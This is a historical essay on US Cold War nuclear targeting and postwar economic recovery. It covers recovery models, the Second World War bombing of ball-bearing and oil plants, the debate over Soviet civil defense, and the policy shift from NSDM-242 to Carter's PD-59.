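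Even a very detailed table can omit something essential. Researchers found that one with 367 sectors left out refractory brick, the heat-resistant lining that furnaces need to operate. They also found that it counted capital equipment at the rate plants normally wear out, not the rate at which a country would need to replace whole plants. Something that costs very little in peacetime will look unimportant in such a table, even if the country would badly need it after an attack.

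### A model that can collapse

FEMA sponsored a different kind of model around 1980. It used system dynamics, which simulates a system in small steps, with the result of each step affecting what people do in the next. The model, described in Pugh-Roberts Associates' *Development of a Dynamic Model to Evaluate Economic Recovery Following a Nuclear Attack* (1980), divided the American economy into 13 sectors. It recalculated each sector's production, supplies, finance, employment, prices and wages in steps of three weeks or less. It also included the psychological responses of managers, consumers and workers.

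They concluded that the economy was highly vulnerable and that recovery would require extensive preparation, including special financial policies and, if possible, continued foreign trade. Hill adds that they found a level of damage beyond which people's psychological responses prevented recovery. They advised civil defense planners to aim to balance the surviving sectors rather than simply maximize survival. This advice would make no sense in a model where any surplus turns into growth.

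Sastry and colleagues at MIT later ran a corrected and modified version to find the smallest attack that would collapse the American economy, concentrating on liquid fuels. In their runs, an attack with as little as 1 to 2 percent of the Soviet arsenal could cause a complete and lasting collapse. They warned that most of the population might starve within months and that survivors might live at a near-medieval level for decades.

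An economy needs fuel to extract, refine and deliver more fuel. If the supply falls below some minimum, each shortage reduces the next period's supply, even if there is plenty of oil in the ground. Shortages also delay refinery repairs, because building energy facilities takes a great deal of energy, steel and transport. The growth rate g in the formula then becomes negative.

| | SRI model, 1973 | FEMA model, about 1980 |
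|---|---|---|
| Sectors | 15 | 13 |
| Supply and demand | Assumed to balance | Can stay out of balance |
| Rebuilding | Follows a fixed two-year lag | Depends on the supplies, labor and finance available at each step |
| Decisions by firms, workers and consumers | Not modeled separately | Respond to conditions, with delays |
| Outcome for the United States | Full recovery within about fifteen years | Possible collapse after much smaller attacks |

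The difference between the models' results seems to depend mostly on whether destroying an industry also slows the work of replacing it. The level of detail can't explain the difference, as the two models have nearly the same number of sectors. In Dresch and Baum's model, a 250-megaton attack that destroyed the refineries cut gross national product (GNP) to 23.7 percent of its prewar level in the first year and 21.8 percent in the second. GNP then rose to 61.4 percent in the third year and 93.7 percent by the fifth. It jumped suddenly because most of the refineries return at once after the two-year lag. In the MIT runs, the country has to rebuild its refineries while it is short of the fuel they used to make.

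Sastry and colleagues left psychological effects out of the MIT study's baseline runs to avoid undue pessimism, and the economy still collapsed. They also left out fallout, damage to electronics from the explosions' electromagnetic pulse, and changes in climate. In the original FEMA study, by contrast, the psychological response prevented recovery beyond the threshold. A planner could therefore believe in one of these routes to collapse without believing in the other.

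There are good reasons to distrust the pessimistic model too. Its equations rest largely on expert opinion about how people make economic decisions. It reproduced two decades of the American economy rather well, but that tested only peacetime behavior, and the model was built to describe conditions far outside that range. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some results depended sensitively on values the user had to supply. They regarded their results as suggestive and trusted the broad trends more than any figure for GNP in a given year. They also looked for the attack most likely to cause a collapse, so their runs are better evidence that a small, well-chosen attack might stop recovery than that an ordinary attack of the same size would.

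### Management and labor

In 1967 the specialists who thought recovery could be rapid usually made good management a condition. Greene and colleagues reached much the same position twelve years later, after reviewing the research and holding more than forty conferences with scientists and officials. They found no single factor that would rule out recovery, but also no way to prove that the country could recover. The main unanswered questions, which they grouped under "management," concerned human behavior, political disorder and restarting the economy.

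*The Effects of Nuclear War* describes what recovery would involve in practice. People would go out to work only if someone guarded their homes and employers paid them in something they would accept. They would also need housing near the surviving factories. A government would want a national survey of surviving stocks, but people might hide what they had for fear of losing it. Owners who couldn't prove their title to a plant would have little reason to repair it.

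Some of these problems would arise after much lighter damage. According to the same study, an attack that left most workers and equipment unharmed would still destroy many of the understandings between producers and consumers on which production depends. Firms would not know what prices to charge or whom to trust with credit, even though a count of surviving factories would show almost no loss.

Modelers had mostly left these matters out. *Civil Preparedness and Post-Attack U.S. Economic Recovery* (1979), a review with more than a hundred works in its bibliography, covers the allocation of resources, communications, finance, social behavior and government authority, and finds that researchers had neither thoroughly analyzed nor modeled most of them. Hill describes a system-dynamics study from the same year by Gardiner and a colleague. Their results suggested that recovery did not follow automatically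 from surviving industry, and that preparation and the management of resources made an important difference. That agrees with the Corland example, but a planner could not use either to predict how well a particular government would perform.

Experts also disagreed about how survivors would behave. According to Greene and colleagues, the psychiatrist Robert Lifton drew pessimistic conclusions from studying survivors of the atomic bombings in Japan. Charles Fritz and Peter Nordlie, who had each spent years studying how people behave in disasters, expected survivors to adapt well. Greene and colleagues found the evidence too weak to list human behavior as an obstacle to recovery. In 1966, Dresch and Ellis wrote that a massive attack's indirect effects on institutions and attitudes might be among its most important, and they doubted that any model could capture the whole of American society.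 In 1973, Dresch and Baum assumed that the government would keep the economy in order.

Labor problems would also complicate recovery. In one set of attacks that Hill describes, a mismatch between surviving workers and surviving factories reduced manufacturing output to about 80 percent of what the factories could have produced. Addington expected a similar mismatch but thought it manageable, because people could do by hand some of the work that machines had done. Manual labor can replace machines more easily in clearing rubble than in running a refinery. The United States would also lose a disproportionate share of its specialists, because many live in large cities. *The Effects of Nuclear War* mentions executives, officials, doctors, scientists and teachers, and says there is no way to measure the lasting effect of losing them and their institutions.

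A model that treats recovery as the rebuilding of capital leaves out the loss of skilled workers, whom investment cannot quickly replace. New machine tools may arrive within two years, but an experienced metallurgist takes much longer to train, and the people who would do the training may be dead.

### What real disasters can and cannot tell

The historical record looks more encouraging than the MIT model. Hill found that studies of natural disasters generally show no long-term effect on regional economies, and often a short-term boost from reconstruction. Dacy and Kunreuther, who studied the 1964 earthquake in Alaska, thought a disaster could even be beneficial, since owners could improve their buildings as they replaced them. In a simulation of an earthquake at Charleston, South Carolina, national economic growth affected the region's future more than the earthquake did.

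That last result shows why the evidence is a poor guide to recovery from a nuclear war. A damaged region recovers because the undamaged country around it sends money, materials and skilled workers, and keeps buying its products. After a large nuclear attack, much of the surrounding country would need help too. Hiroshima received outside help almost immediately, as Sastry and colleagues point out, partly because the bomb exploded high above the city and left little lingering fallout. Several weapons exploding at ground level would keep rescuers away from a city for much longer. Hiroshima shows how one destroyed city recovered in a country with others still standing, so a planner can't extrapolate from it to 250 destroyed cities.

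West Germany after the Second World War is a closer comparison, because the whole country had suffered and both its institutions and its factories needed rebuilding. Hill uses it to study money, taxes, compensation for damage and the organization of the economy, though he accepts that no historical case matches the damage and disruption of a nuclear attack. He concludes that recovery plans should rely less on central administration and price controls than some experts had argued. If he is right, the firm government control that Dresch and Baum counted on to keep growth steady might slow recovery.

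The damaged areas in these cases could get outside help and did not have to cope with widespread radioactive contamination. A country might well lack both advantages after a large nuclear war. However, Hill thought many other countries would probably escape direct damage, and most of the studies he reviewed dealt only with the domestic economy. A country that could still trade with those countries, or seize what they had, might recover much faster than any of these models suggest.

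### What planners could know

By the late 1980s, research had established roughly what a given attack would destroy and identified many of the problems that could follow. It had also clarified that recovery depended on rebuilding before stocks ran out, a condition Winter had described in 1963. In Hill's judgment, nobody had turned this into a definitive numerical assessment. Planners could say with some confidence that an attack on fuel or another widely needed input would delay recovery more than scattered damage of the same value, but not whether the delay would be five years or fifty.

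The most important unknown was how close the enemy would be to the point of collapse. Another hundred warheads might add very little to the recovery time of an enemy well above that point, while a few might make recovery impossible for decades if the enemy was near it. Where that point lay depended on stocks, trade, morale and the competence of whoever was still in charge, and the target list contained no information about most of these.

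When recovery time is uncertain, a cautious civil defense official assumes that recovery will be slow and asks for stockpiles, while a cautious targeting officer assumes that the enemy will recover quickly and asks for more weapons. Models like SRI's would tend to support the targeting officer's request, even though Dresch and Baum had described their results as upper limits.

American planners also had to make these judgments about a Soviet economy with its own prices, institutions and stockpiles. Dresch and Baum had included the Soviet Union in 1973, but their method assumed recovery. By 1987, when Sastry and colleagues published their study, FEMA had commissioned a simulation of the Soviet economy similar to its American one. The first war plan based on NUWEP-74 had taken effect more than a decade earlier.

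## Attacking critical industries and protecting them

Long before researchers modeled recovery from nuclear war, Allied air commanders tried to cripple Germany's war economy by bombing plants that made inputs many industries needed. They achieved little against ball-bearing plants but a great deal against oil plants. By the mid-1970s, Americans were also debating whether a country could protect its industry well enough to recover quickly from any attack.

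### What makes an industry a bottleneck

A bottleneck is an input that many industries need and cannot soon replace or do without. An industry's size does not determine whether its product is a bottleneck. A country that loses its car plants loses a great deal of output, but its steelworks and bakeries can go on working.

Suppose that Corland's factories make 60 units of goods a year before the war and its farms make 40 units of food, for a total output of 100. Its refineries make 10 units of fuel. The farms and factories use all of it, at a fixed rate of 0.1 unit of fuel for each unit of food or goods. Total output can therefore never exceed ten times the fuel supply:

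output ≤ fuel / 0.1

If an attack destroys 7 units of refining capacity, Corland has 3 units of fuel left and can make only 30 units of food and goods, even though every farm and factory is intact. If the attack destroys 7 units of factory capacity instead, output falls only to 93. Even losing 70 percent of its factories would leave Corland with 58 units, nearly twice its output after losing 70 percent of its much smaller refining industry.

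This result depends on the fixed rate and on Corland having no other fuel. Suppose the refineries take two years to rebuild. Corland would normally have made 200 units in that time and now makes 60, so it loses 140. The table adds, one at a time, four kinds of relief that a real country might have.

| Relief added, on top of the rows above | Fuel over two years | Output over two years | Output lost |
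|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 60 | 140 |
| Stocks of 2 units of fuel | 8 | 80 | 120 |
| Substitution, so that users need a fifth less fuel | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| Imports of 1 unit of fuel a year | 10 | 125 | 75 |
| Repair of half the lost refining after one year | 13.5 | 169 | 31 |

Together, the four measures eliminate more than three quarters of the loss, though none would have done so alone. The refineries are still a better target than the factories, but their advantage has shrunk from ten to one to about three to one. Losing 7 units of factory capacity, with half repaired after a year, would reduce output by about 10 units over the same period. An attacker could regain some of the advantage by bombing the refineries again as soon as they reopened, which would return the loss to 75.

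American researchers looked for bottlenecks one industry at a time. Hill reviews their work on eleven industries or groups of industries, including steel, aluminum, rubber, drugs and electric power. A study of one industry can show how much damage an attack would do to it and how long repairs might take, but not easily how well the rest of the economy would manage without its product, which determines whether the industry is a bottleneck.

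### Ball bearings and oil in the Second World War

The best evidence from a real war comes from the US Strategic Bombing Survey, whose staff followed the Allied armies into Germany to inspect bombed plants, collect records and question officials. Air University Press's *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987) reprints the survey's summary report of September 1945.

Ball bearings looked like an ideal target because German war production could not do without them and about half of the output came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. American bombers attacked on August 17, 1943, and production there in September was 35 percent of its earlier level. The Americans came back in October but lost 62 of 228 aircraft, and did not attack the town again for four months.

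During the pause, the German government gave one official unlimited priority for men and materials, and began to disperse the industry. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and manufacturers drew on substantial stocks. Germany could also buy bearings from Sweden. Many machines were still usable, because the bombs had damaged them much less than the buildings around them. By the autumn of 1944 production was back to its earlier level, despite further raids. The survey's staff found no evidence that the whole campaign had measurably affected essential war production.

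So Germany had every kind of relief listed in the Corland table. But this doesn't prove that bearings were the wrong target. The Allies dropped only about 12,000 tons of bombs on bearing plants, half of one percent of their total in the European air war, and they gave the Germans four months to recover from the worst attack.

The oil campaign was much more persistent. Thirteen synthetic fuel plants and a few smaller ones were Germany's main source of oil and its only source of aviation gasoline. The main plants were making 316,000 tons a month when the attacks began in May 1944. Their output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September.

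German repair crews worked as hard as they had on the bearing plants, and as many as 350,000 men took part. At Leuna, the largest plant, they restored some production within about ten days of the first raid. Bombers hit it again in late May, but by early July the crews had it running at 75 percent of capacity, and the bombers returned. Allied aircraft attacked Leuna 22 times and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it, more than on the entire bearing industry. From the first attack to the end of the war, the plant's production averaged 9 percent of capacity.

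Fuel had been tight throughout the war, and the remaining stocks lasted only about six months. The air force cut pilot training. Early in 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks against the Soviet army on the Vistula, but the tanks ran out of gasoline and the Soviets overran them. The raids also cut the supply of nitrogen, which the fuel plants produced and which Germany needed for both explosives and fertilizer. Monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons to about 20,000, and by the end manufacturers were filling shells partly with rock salt.

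The German government at first protected its supply of explosives by taking nitrogen from farmers. A few weeks before the surrender, Albert Speer, the minister in charge of production, returned it to them because he had decided that the war was lost and the next year's crop mattered more. A nitrogen plant could therefore support the war one month and recovery the next, so bombing it would be an attack on both.

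Oil differed from bearings in two main ways. The fuel plants were too large and complex for the Germans to disperse easily, and the Allies, who had largely defeated the German air force by then, could bomb them repeatedly. The effect of the oil campaign alone is hard to determine because Soviet troops took Romania's oil fields in August 1944 and Germany was suffering many other setbacks at the same time. The survey's staff warned against assuming that what had worked or failed in Europe would do so under other conditions.

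Drawing lessons for nuclear war is even harder. The German economy had considerable slack, with many factories still running a single shift. A nuclear warhead would also destroy machines that ordinary bombs left usable and kill many of the people who might repair them, so an attacker might not need to return to the same plant 22 times. But an attacker that had fired most of its missiles on the first day could not carry out such repeated strikes.

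### The 1979 study of attacks on refineries

In *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment considered a nuclear exchange in which each side fired no more than ten missiles at the other's oil refineries. In the case they described, the American missiles destroyed 73 percent of Soviet refining capacity. The analysts expected this to set back Soviet economic progress by many years and lower the standard of living "from austere to grim." They thought recovery might resemble the years after the Second World War, with slow but steady improvement.

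The analysts did not expect the economy to collapse. If no further attacks followed, the government would stay in control and almost everything except the refineries would still be standing. The analysts examined each sector of the economy to see what could fail.

Farming alone used about a third of Soviet gasoline and diesel, more than the surviving refineries could make. The government would probably send students, factory workers and perhaps soldiers into the fields, and might slaughter much of the country's livestock to save fuel and grain. If it did, people would eat well for three months but might then have no meat for two decades. Freight would move from trucks to railways, some of them electrified, and the Soviets had old steam locomotives in storage. Electricity production would probably fall by only 10 to 15 percent. In Corland, where every unit of output needs fuel at a fixed rate,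 the same damage would cut total output by 73 percent.

The analysts thought the Soviet Union would change less than the United States because its planners were used to moving workers and materials by order. But *The Effects of Nuclear War* explains that hardship might well be greater in the Soviet Union. American farms used only a small share of the nation's petroleum and could probably keep up their output, and Americans could turn down their heating by several degrees without harm. Soviet citizens had longer winters and less to give up. The United States might also rebuild in a way that used less petroleum, which would be difficult for the Soviet Union because it already used much of its oil on necessities.

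How much oil an economy uses is therefore a poor guide to how badly it needs oil. A country that burns a great deal in private cars can cut its use substantially in an emergency, whereas a poorer country that burns much less may have almost nothing to cut.

This forecast is much less gloomy than the later MIT simulations, in which fuel shortages also delayed refinery repairs. The refinery analysts assumed that officials could still direct fuel to where it would do the most good, although they were unsure how quickly. Neither group could test its assumption, but the comparison suggests that the damage from losing a bottleneck industry depends heavily on how soon someone can ration the remaining supply.

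The analysts also expected the Soviet government to spend some of its scarce resources on underground refineries in case of another attack. That spending would slow recovery even if the attack never came.

### Boeing's case for protecting industry

A defender has four main ways to protect its ability to recover. It can spread factories out (dispersal), shield the machinery inside them (hardening), stockpile fuel, materials and spare equipment, and move people out of cities (evacuation). On November 17, 1976, Thomas K. Jones told a congressional committee that the Soviet Union was doing enough of this to undermine American deterrence. Jones was a manager at Boeing Aerospace and had spent three years with the American delegation to the strategic arms talks. His testimony and Boeing's report are in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977).

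Boeing's team had followed the instructions in Soviet civil defense manuals, using the company's plant at Auburn, Washington, as a model. The simplest Soviet method was to pack machines in sandbags or earth, which Jones said would protect them against blast pressures of up to about 80 pounds per square inch. The team improved on this by surrounding each machine with crushable material, such as foamed plastic or metal chips from the workshop floor, before covering it with soil. The soil formed an arch that carried the blast pressure around the machine.

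They tested the method with conventional explosives, the largest equivalent to 500 tons of TNT. A large grinding machine survived 200 pounds per square inch with a slight dent. The testers dug out a small motorcycle that had been subjected to 600 pounds per square inch, started it and drove it away. Jones concluded that a well-packed machine could survive within a few hundred feet of a 40-kiloton nuclear explosion, or 2,000 feet from a one-megaton explosion. He estimated that the United States could protect its industry against 200 to 300 pounds per square inch for about $2.5 billion to $3 billion.

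More boldly, he claimed that if the Soviet Union evacuated its people and dispersed its industry, it could recover from an all-out American attack in two to four years, while the United States would need about twelve. He thought that about 98 percent of the Soviet population could survive, even if the United States targeted the evacuation areas. The survival rate mattered because Boeing's economists had found that losing half the workers would delay recovery three times as long as losing half the capital.

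The tests are good evidence that machines can survive a blast, but much weaker evidence that a factory could reopen, because a grinding machine is useless without electricity, metal and an operator. Jacques Gansler, a Pentagon official who testified the same morning, pointed out that a country would have to protect its power sources and much of its civilian economy as well as its arms plants.

Jones's recovery times came from models of the two economies that used experience from the Second World War. Representative Parren Mitchell found a rapid recovery from all-out nuclear war hard to believe and objected that Hiroshima was not comparable. Jones agreed that Hiroshima was not enough by itself and said the team had modeled the whole Soviet economy. But the postwar recoveries his team drew on had benefited from outside help.

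Senator William Proxmire asked whether the United States could still cripple Soviet production by attacking a few choke points, such as rail centers, power plants or ball-bearing factories. Jones replied that Boeing had looked for an "Achilles heel" and not found one. A detailed study of Soviet transportation, for example, had found no attack on it that would delay recovery.

### The official replies

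Jones said that Boeing got its data from American intelligence agencies, but the agencies were still studying the subject. According to the National Security Council memorandum *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (October 1977), they generally agreed on the main points, except for the State Department, which was less worried than the others.

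The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) contradicts much of what Jones had told Congress about Soviet factories. Its analysts found that the Soviets were not dispersing their industry significantly. The Soviets had often built new plants next to old ones and had filled the open spaces at fuel depots with more storage tanks. The analysts found little evidence of a general hardening program, and judged that even a week of preparation would hardly reduce the immediate blast damage to industrial buildings. The CIA's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary* also describes hardening and dispersal as slow or, in some cases, not happening.

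Jones had based part of his case on the fact that most new Soviet industry was outside the large cities, but this did not necessarily make it much safer. *The Effects of Nuclear War* gives the example of the Kama River truck works, which covered an area the size of Manhattan and made about a fifth of all Soviet motor vehicles.

The CIA took evacuation more seriously. It estimated that an American retaliatory attack would cause well over 100 million Soviet casualties if the Soviets had only a few hours to prepare. With a week or more to evacuate and build shelters, they might reduce this to the low tens of millions, about half of them deaths. The CIA assumed that the United States would aim at military and economic targets and not at the population, and it counted only casualties in the first month.

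The CIA expected stocks of petroleum and coal to last perhaps a month at the prewar rate of use, although rationing and lower demand would stretch them. Undamaged factories probably had enough materials for several weeks. After that, production would depend on transport and electric power. The agency disputed the facts behind Jones's estimate that recovery would take two to four years, but did not give its own estimate.

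The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was harsher in a December 1978 study, which *The Effects of Nuclear War* quotes. It dismissed the hardening of surface plants as "a futile exercise" and judged that putting them underground would not save them either if an attacker aimed at them. It also thought that Soviet civil defense would do so little for the economy that the country could not support many of its evacuees and injured after the attack.

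### Whether an attacker could cancel the protection

The Boeing tests and ACDA's conclusion can be reconciled because a machine that survives a few hundred feet from an explosion will not survive a direct hit. The Office of Technology Assessment thought there was no practical way to protect a factory against an accurate weapon aimed directly at it. Hardening could help a factory near some other target, and could prevent one warhead from destroying several buildings.

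Suppose a country has 1,000 factories in 100 groups of ten, and one warhead can wreck an entire unprotected group. An attacker with 100 warheads can destroy all 1,000 factories. If hardening or wider spacing forces the attacker to use one warhead per factory, the same arsenal destroys only 100. To destroy all 1,000, the attacker would then need far more warheads, or larger ones. It could also explode them closer to the ground, which raises the maximum blast pressure but slightly reduces the area of moderate damage. Jones estimated that, because of dispersal, a Soviet industrial complex would take eight times as much explosive power to destroy as a typical American one with the same floor area.

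But the attacker could also use the same 100 warheads on the 100 factories that matter most. If these include every refinery, the other 900 factories survive with no new fuel. This kind of protection therefore works better against an attacker trying to destroy most of a country's industry than against one targeting a bottleneck, especially since refineries and chemical plants may be impossible to harden. *The Effects of Nuclear War* doubted for a related reason that saving machinery would make much difference to recovery, since nobody knew whether a country could save enough of it. Jones's best answer was that no such bottleneck existed. The refinery study suggests that one did, although losing it would have slowed Soviet recovery, not prevented it.

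Stockpiles can temporarily make up for a bottleneck, and a defender can hide some of them, but an attacker can destroy any it finds.

Evacuation is harder to counter. Jones accepted that an attacker could overcome missile defenses, or large shelters inside cities, for less than they cost to build. He argued that overcoming an evacuation would cost the attacker more than it cost the defender, because evacuation was cheap and spread people over too wide an area to attack effectively. According to Boeing, the American weapons that survived a Soviet first strike could kill unprotected people by blast, heat and immediate radiation in at most 3 percent of Soviet territory. The United States could spread lethal fallout over as much as 15 percent by exploding its weapons at ground level, but this would halve their effectiveness against industry.

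ACDA thought the United States could kill far more evacuees than Jones estimated. It put Soviet deaths after an evacuation at 25 million to 35 million, rising to between 70 million and 85 million if the United States fired its reserve weapons at the evacuees and exploded its weapons at ground level. Boeing's lowest estimate was 2 percent of the population, or about 5 million people. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about shelter. Boeing assumed that nearly everyone would dig an adequate shelter, while ACDA assumed that a third to two thirds of the evacuees would have little protection from fallout. Frozen or muddy ground would have made ACDA's assumption more plausible, because shelters would have been harder to dig.

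An attacker could therefore at least partly defeat evacuation, but only by deliberately killing civilians and using weapons it might otherwise have used against industry. Schlesinger had ruled out killing civilians as an aim in 1974. A defender who protects both its people and its factories forces an attacker with a limited arsenal to choose between them, although neither is made safe.

Such preparations are also hard to hide. Jones himself said that the United States would know almost at once if the Soviets began to evacuate their cities, and that the evacuation would take about three days. That would give the Americans time to put more bombers and submarines on alert. ACDA thought the extra weapons alone could offset the benefit of city shelters.

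Proxmire asked what would happen if the attacks continued for weeks or months. Jones answered with a case in which the United States fired all its weapons at once, but since 1974 American guidance had required planners to keep some in reserve. A machine under a mound of earth cannot contribute to recovery until its owners dig it out and the evacuated workers return to operate it. Boeing thought some production around Seattle could resume 4 to 12 weeks after an attack. An enemy that still had weapons and could still see the plants could wait until then and strike again, as the Allied bombers had done at Leuna.

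## Why US guidance moved away from recovery after 1977

When Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, American planners had been under orders for almost three years to prolong Soviet postwar recovery, but they still had no good way to estimate how long recovery would take. Over the next three and a half years, his administration shifted the emphasis to Soviet armed forces, the systems that controlled them, and the industry that would keep them fighting. It kept the ability to destroy the rest of Soviet industry, but mainly as a threat it could carry out later.

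### Industry for fighting and industry for rebuilding

War-supporting industry matters for as long as the fighting lasts, whereas recovery industry matters for years or decades afterward.

Suppose Corland fights a 90-day war. Its arms factories have enough steel for six months, but its army has little fuel or ammunition in reserve.

| Plant destroyed at the start | Effect on the war | Effect on rebuilding |
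|---|---|---|
| Ammunition plant | The army gets no new shells | Almost none |
| Steelworks | None, because the arms factories use their stocks | Steel is short for years |
| Refinery | The army gets no new fuel | Tractors and trucks lack fuel until the refinery reopens |

The refinery fits both categories, but the two purposes call for different attacks. To cut off the army's fuel, a planner would only need to wreck the pumps and storage tanks and close the refinery for four months. To delay rebuilding, the planner would want to destroy the distillation units, which might take three years to replace. The attack on the army's fuel is also more urgent, because each day of delay gives the army another day's fuel. An attack meant to delay rebuilding could come several weeks later with little loss of effect, since a refinery cannot move.

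The category also depends on how long the war lasts. If the fighting went on for a year, Corland's arms factories would run out of steel, so the steelworks would also count as war-supporting industry.

### The 1977 studies and the Sloss review

Carter's first directive on nuclear strategy, PD-18 of August 1977, left NSDM-242 in force while the Pentagon reviewed targeting. The National Security Archive's annotated document collection *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) reports that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, then asked the Pentagon to analyze several attack options. One would target 70 percent of all Soviet economic, political and military "recovery resources," along with 90 percent of all other identified military targets and their command and communications.

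The 70 percent figure came from the old guidance, although it now covered political and military resources as well as economic ones. Brzezinski was asking what such an attack could achieve, not endorsing it. He had complained to Carter in March that most options produced under NSDM-242 were "massive in both direct and collateral damage."

Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, gave the main study to a team under Leon Sloss, a former State Department official. Brown sent Carter the team's findings in November 1978 (Brown 1978, *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review*). Impeding Soviet recovery was still the first objective of the general war plans. Planners had to meet the other three objectives, against leadership, nuclear forces and conventional forces, only "to the extent practicable."

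Sloss's team was not sure that threatening Soviet recovery was the most effective deterrent, particularly in situations short of general war. It expected the planned attacks to cut Soviet GNP sharply, but could not say whether they would impede recovery in the long term. It also had "no confidence" that the attacks would prolong Soviet recovery more than American recovery if both sides launched massive strikes. This last finding undermined NUWEP-74 the most, because the aim of that guidance was to leave the United States stronger than its enemy after the war.

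The planned attacks on Soviet conventional forces looked no better. They covered only fixed installations, and the troops would have left with their stocks if they had a plausible amount of warning, so many of the warheads would have hit empty or half-empty barracks. The surviving army could then have seized industry in Western Europe and the Middle East, which would also have undercut the attack on Soviet recovery.

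The team thought planners were "quite arbitrary" in assigning value to Chinese targets. Much of the demand for weapons came from a rule that put at least one weapon on industry in each of the top 125 urban areas, even though more than half of Chinese industry was in 25 cities. The team also doubted that threatening industry would deter a mainly agrarian country from attacking its neighbors, and recommended taking China out of the main war plan.

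Soviet civil defense was a further difficulty, because the team expected recovery to be significantly affected if the Soviets could shelter a large part of their skilled labor force. William Odom, an army officer and strong advocate of civil defense, was Brzezinski's military assistant. In *History of the Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine* (1980), he recalled that Pentagon analyses repeatedly found that evacuation could save several tens of millions of people from immediate death. Aiming weapons at the evacuees made little difference, because the United States had too few weapons to pursue a dispersed population. The disarmament agency's 1978 study reached a different conclusion.

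The Sloss team described four alternatives to the existing policy:

- Keep the destruction of industry as the backbone of deterrence, but redefine "impeding recovery" and make the forces better able to survive a long war. (The government has not released the new definition.)
- Concentrate on denying the Soviets any confidence in a favorable outcome. Impeding long-term recovery would no longer be a specific objective of the SIOP, though the United States would keep the ability to destroy Soviet industry and hold it back as long as the Soviets spared American cities and industry.
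- Add a much stronger ability to limit damage to the United States, with more weapons against Soviet nuclear forces and better defenses.
- Rely more heavily on assured destruction of industry, population or cities.

Brown told Carter that the United States should adopt at least the policy of denying a favorable outcome, and consider moving some way toward damage limitation if the budget allowed. He also wanted the National Security Council to reconsider attacks meant to impede recovery, citing "our limited understanding of the recovery process itself."

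### The meetings of April 1979

On April 4, 1979, Brown presented the review to a cabinet-level committee and said he was not urging a big change. Spurgeon Keeny, deputy director of the disarmament agency, disagreed, arguing that the study would shift the emphasis from urban-industrial targets to military ones. Brown replied that the shift was small.

The committee then discussed what deterred Soviet leaders. According to the National Security Archive, Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance agreed that the threat to the Soviet population did. Nobody proposed targeting civilians as such, but everyone in the room understood that attacking industry would also kill people living nearby. Brown disagreed with Brzezinski and Vance and was inclined to put more weight on military and leadership targets.

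Brzezinski could consistently take this view and then push for a directive that gave military targets more emphasis, because the threat that best deters a government in peacetime need not be the one a president would want to carry out first. He argued at the same meeting that all-out war became more likely if an "all out spasm war" was the only nuclear war the United States could fight. The United States could keep the threat to cities in reserve while giving the president other options.

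His staff worried that the committee would settle for a new set of percentages. In a 1979 memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, they warned against replacing a goal such as 70 percent of economic recovery with one such as 60 percent of ethnic Russians and 50 percent of Ukrainians, which they called a "paralyzing nonchange decision." They wanted attacks that would support military operations and serve war aims chosen at the time. This objection to targeting recovery was more basic than the one in the Sloss review, because even if planners had known exactly how to delay Soviet recovery by twenty years, the delay might have had nothing to do with the reason for the war.

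### What PD-59 changed

Brown publicly explained the evolving policy in his January 1979 annual report and called it the "countervailing strategy," according to a May 1980 White House memorandum in the National Security Archive (1980). Carter made the policy official by signing PD-59 on July 25, 1980.

*Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, as published by the Office of the Historian, sets a different aim from the 1974 guidance. An adversary contemplating aggression should see that no plausible outcome would be a victory "on any plausible definition of victory." If deterrence failed, the United States should be able to keep the adversary from achieving its war aims, inflict losses greater than its gains, and bargain for an end to the war on acceptable terms. The declassified text, which is missing only one line, does not contain the word "recovery."

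Carter wanted the ability to put the "major weight of the initial response" on military and control targets. He listed four categories of military target: nuclear forces, military command and intelligence, all other military forces, and factories that provide "immediate support" to wartime operations. Because the support must be "immediate", Corland's ammunition plant and refinery would count as military targets but its steelworks would not, at least in a short war.

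A different part of the directive covered general industry. It required planners to provide options for attacking industry, along with the political control system, either promptly or after a relatively long delay. The directive's limits on collateral damage show how far the emphasis had moved since NUWEP-74, which had required a weapon on industry in every leading Soviet urban area. In planning attacks on other targets, planners were now to limit damage to urban areas, population and general industry as far as they could while still destroying the intended target.

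A month later Brzezinski explained the difference to Carter in *The Carter Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine* (Brzezinski 1980), a memorandum based on one by Odom. He wrote that NSDM-242 had put most emphasis on postwar recovery resources, "i.e. cities and industry." PD-59 kept this emphasis only insofar as it kept the SIOP. For all other attacks, and even within the SIOP "after economic recovery targets are hit," it shifted the emphasis to military forces, their command systems and war-supporting industry.

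This implies a smaller change than the directive's text does. Brzezinski seems to have assumed that the SIOP would still cover recovery targets first, while Carter had asked for a response that could begin with military and control targets and leave general industry for later. These positions are compatible if PD-59 added new ways of fighting without removing the old plan. Odom had wanted to abolish the SIOP, but he included a section on preplanned options to avoid shocking the officers responsible for it.

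By December, Odom was complaining that the SIOP might use up most American weapons on Soviet recovery targets and leave the bulk of the Soviet army "free to roam" Europe. He also called the new directives "essentially a paper policy" that had not significantly affected budgets, weapons programs or military procedures. The change in guidance is therefore much better documented than any change in the planned targets.

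Much of the press coverage also exaggerated the change by suggesting that the United States had previously aimed mainly at cities. Leitenberg (1981), in *Presidential Directive (P.D.) 59*, argued that the United States had mainly targeted military forces since at least 1960. This is consistent with the 1974 guidance, which gave industry first priority for weapons but not necessarily the largest number.

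### The argument for the change

The documents contain the argument in pieces. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war.
2. They valued military success and political control more than economic assets.
3. Nobody could predict how much an attack on industry would delay Soviet recovery.
4. A threat to military and control targets would therefore deter them better than a threat to recovery.

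The Sloss team relied on what it called a fairly broad consensus among American intelligence agencies and specialists that the Soviets seriously planned to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. Winning meant finishing with forces that could dominate the postwar world. The team added that Soviet leaders knew how destructive such a war would be and wanted to avoid it.

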